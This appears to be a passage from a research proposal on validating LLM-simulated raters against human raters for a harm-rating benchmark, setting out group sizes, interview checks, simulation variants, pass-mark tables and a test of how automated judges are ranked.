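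The study needs two separate groups of human raters. The reference group supplies 50 ratings per pair, which are treated as the correct answers. The second group supplies 25 per pair and serves as the human pilot that the simulation would replace. Without this second group, nobody could tell whether a simulation that performed poorly was any worse than an ordinary pilot. If each person rates 20 pairs chosen at random, the study needs 150 people in the reference group and 75 in the pilot. Their 4,500 ratings would cost about $540 in wages, at 12 cents each.

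Ratings can't reveal misunderstandings, so before the rating starts, another 30 people should each talk through ten pairs with an interviewer, which gives five interviews per pair. The researchers could plant faults in some pairs to see who finds them, then correct those faults before the raters see the pairs. The simulated respondents would go through the same interviews, and two people who don't know which transcripts are human would list the faults they find in each.

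The researchers should run the simulation in at least three ways: with personas matched to the raters, with no personas, and by asking the model how 100 people's ratings would probably be distributed. Using models from two developers would show whether the results depend on one company's training. The researchers should also compare the simulation with methods that take almost no effort, such as a single direct rating from a model, a standard moderation classifier, and a tiny human pilot with two raters per pair.

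These pass marks would be a reasonable starting point:

| Job | Measure | Simple comparison | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding faulty wording | Share of faults from at least two human interviews that the simulation also finds | One model reviewing the text | 75%, with false alarms on at most 10% of sound pairs |
| Ranking by harm | Rank correlation with the reference group | Two raters per pair, expected to score about 0.69 | A 95% interval entirely above 0.69 |
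| Choosing 30 pairs | Number of the reference group's 30 most harmful pairs selected | Random choice, about 15 | 25 |
| Finding divisive pairs | Number of the ten pairs with the widest human spread that are in the simulation's top ten | Random choice, one or two | 6 |
| Comparing groups | Average difference between parents and other adults | Assuming no difference | Right direction, and off by less than half the real difference |
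| Ranking automated judges | Rank correlation between results on the chosen 30 pairs and on all 60 | 30 random pairs | 0.90, and better than the random pairs |

With 60 pairs, the simulation would need a correlation of about 0.81 to pass the second test. The human pilot of 25 raters should reach a correlation of about 0.94 and select about 27 of the 30 most harmful pairs, so a simulation that selected 25 would be somewhat worse than the pilot but perhaps good enough. If the real difference between parents and other adults is close to zero, the fifth test is meaningless and the researchers should report it as inconclusive.

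The last test, which matters most to anyone who uses the benchmark, is whether the 30 pairs chosen by simulation rank automated judges in the same order as all 60 pairs do. The researchers would run about 20 judges on all 60 pairs, score them against the reference ratings, and compare the two rankings. They should then repeat the scoring with simulated ratings as the answer key. If judges from the simulator's own developer rise in the ranking, the simulated key probably favours them.

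The researchers could also use the same data to test the procedure at the start of this section. They could hide the human ratings of 40 random pairs, use the human ratings of the other 20 to correct the simulated ratings, and compare the corrected ratings of the 40 with the hidden human ratings. Because all the ratings already exist, they could repeat this with a thousand different random subsets and see how often 20 pairs give misleading results.

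Developers retrain their models without notice, so researchers would need to repeat the simulated part of the study from time to time. They could reuse the human ratings if they kept some private so that later models couldn't memorize them.
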